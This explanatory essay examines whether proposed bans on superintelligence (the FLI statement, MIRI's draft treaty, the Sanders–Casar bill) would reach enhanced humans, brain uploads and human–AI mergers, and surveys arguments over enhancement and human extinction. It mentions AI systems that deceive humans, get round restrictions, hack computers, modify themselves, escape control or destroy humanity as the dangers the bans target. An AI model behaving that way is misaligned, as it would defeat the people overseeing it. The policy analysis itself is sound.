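# Should a ban on superintelligence also cover enhanced humans, uploads and human–AI mergers?

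## Which routes to superintelligence the proposed bans cover

Superintelligence means a mind that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, whatever it is made of. Most people who use the word today mean a machine, and the campaigners and legislators who want to prohibit superintelligence write about artificial intelligence (AI). Such a mind might also come from altering human biology, copying human brains into computers, or joining brains to machines. People who agree that superintelligent AI would be dangerous disagree sharply about these other routes. Some would stop AI and use the time to make humans more intelligent. Others think a greatly altered human would itself be a threat or an affront.

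AI is the nearest route to superintelligence. Developers train AI systems with large amounts of data and computing power, and the systems become more capable as training scales up and algorithms improve. A superintelligent AI system is usually called artificial superintelligence (ASI). The worry behind the bans is mostly about alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its makers or humanity intend.

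Human intelligence enhancement means raising the cognitive ability of biological humans. Parents using in vitro fertilisation might choose among embryos by genetic score, a clinic might edit many genes at once, or adults might take drugs that improve memory. The genetic methods are slow because an embryo has to grow up before anyone benefits.

Whole brain emulation would copy a mind instead of designing one. A laboratory would scan a person's brain in fine detail and run a computer model of it accurate enough to think as that brain did. The resulting mind is called an upload. Nobody has done this with a human brain. An upload might be no smarter than the person it came from, but it would be software, so someone could try to speed it up or alter it.

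A brain–computer interface passes signals between a brain and a computer. Existing devices let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech. A human–AI merger would go much further, because a connected AI system would carry out part of the person's thinking, and it might become hard to tell where the person stopped and the AI began.

### What the proposals prohibit

The best-known call for a ban came in October 2025 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its one-sentence statement, which Hardin (2026) gives in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting the ban. The early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the broadcaster Steve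 Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

That sentence does not contain the word "artificial", so taken alone it would apply to a superintelligent mind of any kind, including one that began as a person. But FLI's announcement defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". The signatories' remarks also suggest that they had AI in mind. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, objected to "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The statement has no legal force, so no court will have to interpret its wording. What matters is how the signatories understood it, and they fairly plainly took it to be about AI.

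The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, went further and drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards ASI, possibly for decades. The introduction describes ASI as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The draft articles give more exact definitions, with AI as "a computational system" that performs cognitive tasks and ASI defined by its ability to destroy humanity. They commit each party not to create ASI "by any means".

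That last phrase widens only the list of forbidden methods. The ban still applies only to ASI, which is a kind of AI. The definition of AI is broad because it uses the phrase "a computational system" without requiring that engineers designed the system or trained it on data. Almost anyone would count an upload as a computational system. No treaty body would read the definition to include living brains, even though many cognitive scientists consider them computational systems too and a very literal reading would therefore cover humans. Interpreters give treaty words their ordinary meaning in context, and here the context is a definition of artificial intelligence. MIRI also favours human enhancement, which makes it even less likely that the drafters meant to include brains.

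The operative provisions of Scher and colleagues' draft cover chips, training and research. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of computing work) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025). These limits would also affect anyone who wanted to use the same hardware to run a brain emulation.

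Limits on research matter more for the other routes. Scher and colleagues would restrict "certain machine learning-related research" and might later add "other AI paradigms if those paradigms seem likely to lead to ASI", because a different way of building AI could need far less computing power than today's methods, and limits on chips would then fail to stop it. Brain scanning is not machine learning research, so the initial restrictions, as the paper describes them, would not cover it. The paper leaves unclear whether emulation could later count as another "AI paradigm". Emulation would run a mind on a computer without today's training methods, which is roughly what the clause is meant to cover, but Scher and colleagues seem to have had rival AI techniques in mind. Gene editing would not count as an AI paradigm under any reading.

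The third proposal is a bill, so its exact wording could one day decide whether someone goes to prison. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, with a short summary and a press release that describe the banned systems differently. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines ASI as an AI system with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that someone could easily modify to have them. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence" and doesn't mention systems that only match it.

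The bill its sponsors unveiled on 23 September seems to use the narrower definition. The Associated Press had the text first, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the definition covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could destroy or disempower humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) likewise has "exceeds human cognition across domains". Both articles paraphrase the bill and may have shortened its wording, but the two reporters independently left out "match", so the summary may be unreliable on this point.

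The bill's second prohibition is wider. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, the sponsors define a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and they list six. Nobody would be allowed to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call lists three others: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

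Other legislative efforts are also limited to AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills against superintelligent AI in the United States and Britain. Casar has since floated a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, which would be even further from covering enhanced humans. The terminology may be getting looser, though. Roll Call reported that President Trump wants to call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. If legislators adopted that usage, they would drop the word "artificial", which is all that now keeps the human routes outside the bans.

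### When the prohibitions would end

FLI would keep its prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Public buy-in would still be a real hurdle. In a poll that FLI published with the statement, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development.

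Scher and colleagues leave the details of their conditions open to negotiation. They suggest an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems, an established consensus that methods for aligning ASI work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Governments might also ask for progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, would ban superintelligence permanently, though its pause on advanced AI would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in force.

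These conditions also suggest that the drafters had AI in mind. A consensus that ASI-alignment methods work would give little indication of whether a gene-edited child will grow up to be a decent person. The word "controllably" fits a person even less well, because someone whom others can reliably control is not free. Anyone who wanted to extend either prohibition to enhanced humans or uploads would have to write new conditions for ending it, as well as delete the word "artificial".

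### Four test cases

The table applies the literal wording of each proposal to four hypothetical minds to show where that wording fails. Unless otherwise noted, the entries for uploads assume that an upload counts as AI, which is debatable.

| Case | FLI statement | MIRI draft agreement | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-edited genius | Outside: a human, not AI | Outside, unless a brain is "a computational system" | Outside: not an AI system |
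| Upload at ordinary human level | Outside: does not outperform all humans | AI by definition, but not ASI | Inside if the test is "match or exceed"; outside the main ban if it is "exceeds", but probably inside through the precursor traits |
| Upload made vastly smarter | Inside | Inside, if it could destroy humanity | Inside |
| Person with an implant linked to a frontier AI | Person outside; AI inside only if superintelligent by itself | Person outside; AI subject to the limits on training | Person outside; AI probably inside through the precursor traits |

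The gene-edited genius is the easy case. The clinic might break laws or treaties against altering human heredity, but it would not break a ban on superintelligence under any of the three proposals. Enhanced people could still affect how the bans work. FLI and the bill's sponsors both measure AI against humans, so the threshold rises as humans improve. An AI that outperforms everyone alive in 2026 might not outperform everyone alive in 2070, if by then some thousands of people owe their abilities to gene editing. A court could fix the comparison at the date of enactment, though the reported wording gives it no instruction to do so. MIRI mostly avoids the difficulty because its articles define ASI by what it could do to humanity. (Even there, a cleverer humanity would presumably be harder to destroy.)

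An ordinary upload, meaning an average mind running on a computer, falls outside the FLI definition because it does not outperform humans in general. The MIRI draft would class it as AI, since it is a computational system performing cognitive tasks, but not as ASI, since it lacks superhuman ability. The draft's purpose extends somewhat further than its definition. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI progress before anyone creates human-level systems that could automate AI research, and an upload of a good AI researcher could do AI research. A governing council might well act against such an upload on the basis of the agreement's purpose, but it could not rely on the definition of ASI.

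The Sanders–Casar summary covers the same upload almost by definition, because a faithful emulation matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. With "exceeds" in place of "match or exceed", the main ban no longer covers it. The summary's phrase about systems that "can easily be modified" might still cover it, if the sponsors kept that phrase, because an emulation might think faster than any human once its operators bought more hardware.

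The precursor traits are so broad that they probably cover an upload in any case. The sponsors wrote the list to identify dangerous machines, but much of it also describes ordinary people. Nearly every adult can deceive, a good programmer can break into computers, and a trained chemist could help design a weapon. This doesn't matter while the list applies only to AI systems and those systems are all machines that companies have trained, but an upload of almost anyone would meet the test immediately. Reason complains that the list is broad enough to outlaw current AI, and the sponsors' own press material supports this, since they said in it that today's models can hack into computers and automate research.

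All of this assumes that an upload is an "artificial intelligence system", a term the bill's sponsors chose without uploads in mind. A prosecutor would argue that the upload is software, runs on chips and could escape human control. The defence would answer that nobody designed or trained this mind, that it remembers a childhood, and that Sanders spoke throughout of "Big Tech oligarchs" and their models. American courts traditionally resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, which would help a laboratory that had emulated one ordinary volunteer. The laboratory would still be taking a serious risk, because individuals face up to 20 years in prison and Reason reports that the penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

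That defence is much weaker for an upload made vastly smarter. The laboratory would have to argue that a mind which began as a person never becomes artificial, however much its operators rebuild it. That argument would also conflict with the purpose of all three proposals, because a superhuman mind that runs on computers and answers to nobody is close to what the drafters fear. The MIRI draft has the firmest wording on this point, since "a computational system" doesn't specify where the mind came from.

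All three proposals set criteria for the AI and none for the person, which makes someone with an implant a hard case. If the linked AI is itself unlawful, the merger is unlawful too, but only as a consequence. This is the likely result under the Sanders–Casar bill, because frontier models readily show the precursor traits, and a user who kept the model on a private device might be guilty of possessing it. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would prohibit new large training runs but preserve access to current systems that are safe, so someone linked to such a model could perhaps stay linked.

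They would also make exceptions for safe, application-specific AI. The body of the paper gives self-driving cars as an example, and the draft articles name medical technology as a possible exception. A device that turns a paralysed patient's brain signals into speech would easily qualify, but a subscription service that connects a healthy person's brain to a general-purpose frontier model would not. The company selling that service would still have a strong incentive to call it medical.

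None of the proposals clearly covers a person and an AI that could be superintelligent together even if neither is alone. FLI's definition and the reported wording of the bill both apply to the AI system, which would not count as superintelligent by itself. The MIRI draft could cover the pair if an interpreter treated brain and machine as one computational system, but that would bring back the literal reading under which everybody's brain is AI. To cover the pair clearly, a drafter would have to regulate what the person and the AI can do together, and therefore the person's thinking.

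### Destroying a superintelligence that is also a person

Sanders and Casar give the new department the duty to "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence", among others. For a trained AI model, this roughly means deleting every copy of the file that stores it. Destroying an upload, if an upload is a person, means killing someone who has probably committed no crime, since the crime is developing superintelligence and the upload's makers did that.

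The United States Constitution forbids the federal government to deprive any person of life without due process of law, but no court has had to decide whether an upload is a person in that sense. An upload could logically be both "an artificial intelligence system" under the bill and a person under the Constitution, though a judge who had just accepted the first label might be slow to apply the second. An upload would need the protection that the law gives to human beings, because the state may dissolve a legal person of the corporate kind. The same bill provides what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for entities that break it.

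Officials could take the milder step of stopping the emulation and storing it, which might preserve the person indefinitely, though without their consent. The department would also supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities". This is a technical repair in an AI model, but in an upload it would be something like compulsory brain surgery, and removing a capability such as deception may affect the rest of the person's mind.

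Whether an ordinary upload would have to be destroyed depends on the definition of ASI, because the sponsors' summary provides for destroying only ASI. If ASI includes anything that matches human performance, an upload of an average person is ASI, and the department must see that it is destroyed. If ASI must exceed human performance, the same upload is at most a system with precursor traits. Its makers could still go to prison, but the duty to destroy, as the sponsors summarise it, would not apply.

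## The case for stopping AI while enhancing humans

MIRI's draft agreement leaves human biology alone, and two of the institute's leading figures want much more money to go into enhancing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000. He and his colleague Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book that calls for a worldwide halt to the development of ASI. They give their reasons for enhancing humans in the book's online supplement, on a page titled *Why would making humans smarter help?*

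Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment is solvable in principle but that humans are nowhere near solving it. A large part of the problem is that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from an apparent one, so their certainty that a method works is poor evidence that it does. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to alchemy. Knowing how to turn lead into gold, as nuclear physicists do, should feel different from merely believing you know, but the alchemists never noticed the difference. People usually survive mistakes of this kind and try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a mistaken theory of how to align a superintelligence would kill everyone before anybody could learn from it.

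Many AI researchers hope to hand the problem to AI instead. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve a deep problem that the best human researchers can't would already be smart enough to be dangerous. That may be wrong, since a system could be brilliant in one field and quite limited in others. They also argue, more convincingly, that developers have no stock of correct alignment solutions to train an AI on and no way to tell whether a solution it offers is safe. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, whatever produced it, but nobody has a comparable test for an alignment method.

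Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore try to make humans smart enough to solve the problem. They call humans "pre-aligned" because the smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else, and enhanced people would still have human brains and emotions. Their model is Einstein, who worked out general relativity by thinking hard about slight evidence, long before satellite clocks made the effect obvious. People a step or two smarter than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalising. They would still make many mistakes, but they might stop being systematically overconfident, so that the ideas they expected to work would work.

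Readers of *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised two doubts about this. One asked how a person with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. The reply was that the person would only have to design the AI with the right motives, and then nobody would need to control it. The other, more awkward doubt was that if overconfidence is the main problem, AI developers could change how their organisations make decisions without altering anyone's brain. That would surely help, but an organisation that became properly cautious might only discover that it had no solution.

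### Why the halt comes first

Yudkowsky and Soares say that making people smarter than Einstein is not a way to survive 2028 or 2032. They also reject enhancing humans while AI development continues. Medical AI might help biologists produce exceptional people sooner, but those people would have to design a safe superintelligence during an arms race, and they probably couldn't do it fast enough. The plan requires many enhanced researchers, with years or decades to work on the problem and no competitor about to finish first.

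The two authors have talked to biotechnology researchers and think there are promising near-term approaches to enhancement, but they call the outcome "very uncertain" and say they are not experts in the biology. They are more confident that enhancement deserves far more investment than it gets. Although it is the option they currently find most promising, they advise against relying on it alone.

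### From uploading to modest biology

About a year before the book, Soares and Yudkowsky's favourite example of enhancement was uploading. MIRI (2024) wrote in a footnote to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that both thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". It should first pursue cognitive enhancement, "e.g., via uploading", and then let "smarter (trans)humans" work out alignment. In another footnote, Soares proposed that researchers stop trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) from scratch and turn to whole brain emulation or human enhancement. He favoured this partly because regulators would struggle to judge when AI development had become safe enough to resume, whereas he thought the other routes had far lower risks and much clearer criteria for success.

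The 2025 supplement page doesn't mention uploading. It emphasises slow, modest enhancement of people who remain recognisably human, and says these researchers would not have to keep their sanity while turning into "vast superintelligences". The two texts don't contradict each other, since each offers its method as an example, but the later proposal is easier to defend. The claim that enhanced people would share our brain architecture and motives is most convincing when the change is small. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) discusses a much more ambitious scheme, in which repeated embryo selection creates what is effectively a successor species with IQs of 300 or more. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the author's verdict, given in the title, and keep their own plan. Modest biological enhancement also fits better with MIRI's draft agreement, whose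 limits on computing hardware would hinder uploading.

Not everyone agreed that present-day humans should stop trying to solve alignment. A commenter on MIRI's update thought ordinary researchers might solve it within ten years, because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches, and many of those shared the same background assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein dropped the idea. Advocates of enhancement also cite Einstein, but his example supports the commenter at least as well, because he was not enhanced.

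In both versions of the plan, the enhanced researchers' job is to make ASI safe to build. The same update says that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed ASI. Yudkowsky has been blunt that his hopes extend beyond present-day humans. Daniel Faggella interviewed him for The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an episode of a podcast about what should come after humanity. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes an exchange with Faggella in which Yudkowsky considered sacrificing all of humanity to get superintelligences who cared about each other and had fun. If that were "the only way, and a reliable way", he said, "I would ultimately make that trade-off", though he insisted that nobody faces this choice. The remark reflects his ultimate values and has very little bearing on whether enhancement would work,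 but potential allies who put the human species first may reasonably want to know about it.

### The reversal test

Someone who shares all of Yudkowsky's fears about AI might still doubt that a smarter humanity would be safer. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence enhancement, examined the question in two essays, *HIA and X-risk part 1* and *HIA and X-risk part 2*. "HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification, and "X-risk" for existential risk, which here means the risk that AGI kills everyone. He favours enhancement, but he wrote the second essay to collect every plausible reason it might make matters worse. He has in mind gains of perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points, available to anyone who wants them.

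His shortest argument is an application of the reversal test, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The test asks people who oppose an increase in some trait whether they would prefer a decrease, and if not, why the present level should happen to be the best one. Applied to intelligence and AI, it runs:

1. Making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk.
2. It is implausible that the present level of intelligence is exactly the safest.
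3. Therefore, making people more intelligent would probably reduce existential risk.

Benson-Tilsen admits that this is not really a proof. Even if both premises are true, they show only that some higher level would be safer, and a gain of 50 points might overshoot it. The first premise also needs an argument. He assumes in the second essay that all research towards AGI brings disaster closer, and a less intelligent humanity would presumably do that research more slowly. The premise may still be right, because a less intelligent humanity would also be worse at alignment and at governing itself.

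The second premise can fail too, as Benson-Tilsen himself points out. Laws and social norms have developed around people about as clever as people are now. If many people quickly became much cleverer, societies might lose some of their ability to regulate dangerous technologies. The present level of intelligence could then be safest simply because institutions have adapted to it. This argument applies mainly to fast change and is weaker against enhancement that takes generations.

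The test also treats intelligence as a single quantity. Enhancers will tend to raise what they can measure, which mostly means IQ, and wisdom may not rise with it. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The result would be tolerable if the child also gained an adult's self-control, and disastrous otherwise. MIRI's founders originally assumed that greater intelligence brought greater morality, so they wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, according to its 2024 update. Yudkowsky later decided that assumption was completely wrong. The case for enhanced humans therefore has to rest on the decency people have before enhancement.

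Benson-Tilsen has a better argument than the reversal test. He argues that good outcomes usually take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but only a surgeon knows how to make the patient better. He thinks it is likewise much easier to build an AI that wreaks havoc than one that benefits humanity. People who don't care about the results can also keep experimenting, while those who want a safe AGI may get only one attempt and must get it right by thinking. Greater intelligence should therefore help careful people more than reckless ones.

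### Whether enhanced people would build dangerous AI sooner

An obvious worry is that many of the enhanced people would go into AI. Clever people already do, despite years of public warnings, because the work is interesting and pays very well. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives further reasons why enhancement might help AI research more than efforts to make AI safe. Persuading the public and passing laws take time and legwork more than brilliance. Alignment researchers can't yet experiment on the systems that matter most, and they often have to understand one result before they can start on the next, so extra people help them less. Even an equal boost to both fields might not help, because if alignment is already losing the race, speeding up both would only make it lose sooner.

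In his first essay, Benson-Tilsen replies that most leaders of AI research don't want to die, and that smarter ones would see sooner that they were building something lethal. He also argues that if many obviously more capable people said AGI must not be built, the remaining researchers would find it harder to keep up their morale. Millions of geniuses working on cancer and ageing would also weaken the main argument for gambling on AGI. Society now steers clever people into AI, and he says that changing this is itself a hard problem, which more intelligence might help to solve.

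These replies depend on clever people drawing the right strategic conclusions, and the record so far is discouraging. One commenter on the second essay estimated that several million people have an IQ above 145 and observed that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Benson-Tilsen's hope may still be justified for people far above that level, but there are too few of them to tell.

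A halt would reduce the problem by removing the salaries and the giant training runs, but it would not eliminate it. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes large, expensive projects, which inspectors can find by looking for data centres, from exploratory research that people can do with ordinary computers and conversation. Enhancement would directly speed up exploratory research most, because that work depends most on difficult ideas, and it is also the hardest to police under a treaty. As people became more intelligent, a halt would have to rely more on limits on research, which are a secondary part of MIRI's draft agreement.

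### Whether they would seize power

Yudkowsky and Soares call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab by enhanced people. They expect the problem to be manageable if the people chosen are already visibly altruistic, if their intelligence rises slowly, and if they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. They think this might still be difficult, but far easier than controlling a superintelligence whose mind nobody understands.

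The first of those conditions suits adult volunteers but not embryos, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic. An institution could wait for genetically enhanced children to grow up and then hire only the altruistic ones, but the others would be just as intelligent and would work elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen would rely on wide access to enhancement instead of selecting who may be enhanced, which he thinks would be mostly impracticable and ethically fraught. He argues that if only a few people have a powerful technology, a ruthless minority may capture it, or the few may drift away from everyone else's morals. Wide access would also make the law-abiding majority better at restraining the rest. But some people would have to be enhanced first, and he concedes in his second essay that this early cohort might form a close community with shared blind spots and persuade society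 to let it pursue AGI. Wide access would correct that only after later cohorts had grown up.

Neither remedy is complete, and they conflict, because a small team is easier to supervise but a large population is harder for any one group to dominate. It is more reassuring that the proposed enhancement is modest. Someone a step or two beyond von Neumann would still have one body and need allies, which limits how quickly they could take over anything.

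### Whether they would arrive too late

In late 2023 most of MIRI's researchers answered an internal poll about when AGI would arrive, and MIRI reported a median answer of nine years. A child conceived on the day of the poll would be about eight by then. Benson-Tilsen puts a substantial probability on AGI taking many decades, which would give enhanced children time to grow up, but he also thinks it could well arrive within ten years.

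The discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2* includes rough estimates of how long human enhancement might take. One commenter guessed that gains of 20 to 30 IQ points were about 50 years away, but said he hadn't looked into it. A more hopeful participant thought that $200 million to $1 billion might produce strong genetic methods within 5 to 10 years, after which the enhanced children would have to grow up. Brain implants or drugs that worked on adults could in theory be much faster.

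Even on the hopeful estimate, governments might have to hold AI back for half a century. If childhood and education take 20 to 25 years, the first enhanced researchers would start work 25 to 35 years after the funding arrived. The "years or decades" that Yudkowsky and Soares want for the research itself would begin only then. Genetic enhancement would probably come too late without a halt, so its success depends on whether governments can sustain one for that long. One participant in the LessWrong discussion found dramatic enhancement plausible but could "barely see a route to a ban".

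### Stopping AI now and arguing about enhancement later

Yudkowsky and Soares say people who dislike human enhancement can still "shake hands" with them on shutting down frontier AI development, because everyone who wants to stay alive has an interest in a shutdown. They think there will be time to argue about whether enhancement should be "illegal or subsidized" once the immediate danger has passed.

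Postponing the argument over enhancement is sensible politics, because the people who signed FLI's statement would never agree on embryo selection, and a ban that required them to would have far fewer supporters. The delay does favour enhancement somewhat. A ban that covers only AI leaves biological enhancement as legal as it was, and Yudkowsky and Soares are already inviting funders and researchers to get in touch. But opponents of enhancement would lose little by waiting a few years, because genetically enhanced children would take decades to become formidable adults, and legislatures could act in the meantime.

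The disagreement would be harder to avoid when governments considered lifting the ban. Suppose they had agreed to keep it until someone solved alignment, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right that unenhanced humans can't. A country that had also outlawed enhancement would then have accepted a permanent ban on superintelligence, whatever the treaty said about ending it, and some members of the coalition would be happy with that.

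## Humanist and transhumanist objections

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies human extinction, wants the ban on ASI to be permanent. Torres, whose Truthdig article quotes Yudkowsky on sacrificing humanity, agrees with him that an ASI nobody could control would probably kill everyone. But Torres thinks a safe ASI would end the species too. In Torres's view, it would help create posthumans, successors too altered to count as ordinary humans, who would push Homo sapiens aside until it disappeared.

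### Extinction with successors

Torres distinguishes two events that people usually lump together as human extinction. Terminal extinction happens whenever Homo sapiens dies out, and final extinction happens only if it also leaves no successors. A pandemic that killed everyone next year would cause both. If humans created posthumans and then died out, the extinction would be terminal but not final. Torres complains that transhumanists who warn against "human extinction" often mean only the final kind, so ordinary listeners agree with them by mistake.

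"Humanity" is ambiguous, though academics who use it to cover more than our species tend to say so. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites Nick Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include an ASI that had killed every human being. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count any descendants of comparable moral status as human, even non-biological ones. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that the right definition depends on what we value about humans. Successors with reason and kindness could be acceptable to people who mainly value those traits, but not to anyone who values this particular species.

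Torres's case for a permanent ban also depends on the claim that nobody could control an ASI for long. Truthdig quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares a safety method that works for every future version of a self-rewriting system to a perpetual motion machine. Physics rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has found a similar law about AI, so the comparison is only suggestive. It is harder to see why a controlled ASI would end the species, because its controllers could tell it to leave Homo sapiens alone. Torres must be assuming that transhumanists would control it. That is a fair worry about the present AI industry, but it is an argument about who should have power.

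Torres's view of extinction complicates the objection further. The same Torres paper distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, and defines an "equivalence view" on which extinction is bad only if the process causes suffering or cuts lives short. Torres holds this view "with some qualifications". It implies that the end of humanity would not be bad if everyone freely decided to have no children. It also seems to imply the same if everyone freely chose to have posthuman children, or gradually altered themselves until no Homo sapiens remained.

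Torres could answer by citing one of the qualifications, a sympathy for what they call "humanism", which treats the absence of humans as a loss in itself. Or Torres could say that a real transition would never be voluntary for everyone. The second answer is more persuasive, but it implies that the wrong is coercion, which a law could forbid without forbidding enhancement.

### Yudkowsky's words in context

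Torres's charge against Yudkowsky rests largely on quotations. The longest comes from early 2023, when Yudkowsky answered listeners' questions for the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. According to the *Transcript*, a host asked him to imagine humanity still alive in a hundred years and explain how that had happened. Yudkowsky replied that somebody must have solved alignment, and that the superintelligences would be "quite nice" to any humans still living. He then questioned whether it would be ethical to have human children if people could have transhuman ones, and compared having human children in that case to deliberately having a "crippled" child. He would let existing people refuse "brain upgrades". He pictured a happy future of "beings of light" in a computing fabric powered by the sun, and said that people might be sentimental enough to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave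 it as a park.

In Truthdig, Torres quotes Yudkowsky fairly but omits two qualifications. Yudkowsky said he had friends who disagreed with him "so much about this point". He also said that everyone long involved had always been fighting for such a future, then corrected himself with "Maybe not literally everyone". Torres leaves out this correction and attributes the goal to everyone in the AI safety camp.

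The park remark also reads differently in full, because Yudkowsky had just mentioned taking the sun apart and went on to suggest maintaining it so that the Earth could stay a park. He was probably imagining a planet that people had left and wanted to preserve, so the remark is weak evidence that he wants anyone eliminated. The remark about children supports Torres much better, because someone who doubts that it is ethical to have human children doubts that the species should continue.

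Truthdig also quotes Yudkowsky telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he isn't worried about "being replaced by a better organism", only that the organism won't be better. The two men debated in MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), which has a section on "species succession". Truthdig's paraphrase of Yudkowsky's remark about sacrificing humanity changes "ultimately" to "happily". Torres had already used the quotation in an article for Tech Policy Press. Torres's *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) includes the condition that there be no other way but omits Yudkowsky's statement that nobody faces this choice.

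Yudkowsky does seem willing to accept the end of Homo sapiens if the successors are good enough. But Truthdig is wrong to say that he and Soares want ASI "as quickly as possible", since they are asking for a halt that could last decades. They also didn't entirely hide their hopes. A footnote in their book says that Earth-originating life should eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder", as the transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco noted in his Mindplex review, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025).

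### What Torres would prohibit

Torres calls for a law against building ASI but, in these articles, not for a law against enhancing people. Torres's moral objection covers more than the proposed law. In the Tech Policy Press article, Torres applies the term "pro-extinctionism" to the investor Peter Thiel, who wants radically transformed human bodies, and to people who hope to become uploads, but the remedy Torres proposes there is to understand and resist the ideology.

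In an earlier interview, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (Sirius, 2023), Torres said that altering the human germline (the genes that children inherit) to prevent horrific diseases "could be permissible under certain circumstances". But Torres worried that this would open the door to enhancement, and that somebody would then have to decide which changes make a person "better". Torres sympathises with disabled scholars who say they wouldn't want to be changed and who object to a future without people like them.

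The word "TESCREALism" in that title comes from an acronym that Torres coined with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru for transhumanism and six related movements. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. R.U. Sirius, a former editor of a transhumanist magazine, told Torres that around 2007 to 2010 people in the movement mostly discussed life extension and other enhancements, and Torres agreed that the movement varies a good deal. This variation matters for policy because the extinction argument is about replacing humans, and a person with 30 extra IQ points is still a member of Homo sapiens, as are that person's children.

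### Conservative and religious critics

Conservatives are more likely to object to enhancement itself. An essay in The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and ethics, asks why people can't have healthier and happier lives "without giving up on being human altogether". It criticises four books on enhancement written as if their cause "has already won". Such rhetoric can persuade people. Torres told Sirius about once becoming "a sort of transhumanist", mainly because the technologies seemed inevitable and opposing them seemed pointless.

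Conservative critics of human enhancement differ over how much the law should forbid. Francis Fukuyama, a political theorist, argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on a shared human nature, which biotechnology could break up. He wanted an outright ban on reproductive cloning, but for most other techniques he proposed regulators who would permit therapy and restrict enhancement. The President's Council on Bioethics, under the conservative bioethicist Leon Kass, worried in *Beyond Therapy* (2003) that enhancement would lead people to see children as products and achievements as things they had bought, but it recommended no legislation against enhancement.

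The Catholic Church's moral objections go further. In *Dignitas Personae* (2008), the Vatican accepts gene therapy on a patient's ordinary body cells in principle, rejects heritable changes given the present state of research, and rejects genetic enhancement because it encourages a eugenic mentality. The Church also condemns in vitro fertilisation and the discarding of embryos. A Catholic who accepts this teaching therefore has to oppose embryo selection for any trait, whereas secular critics usually have to argue that selecting for intelligence is worse than selecting against disease.

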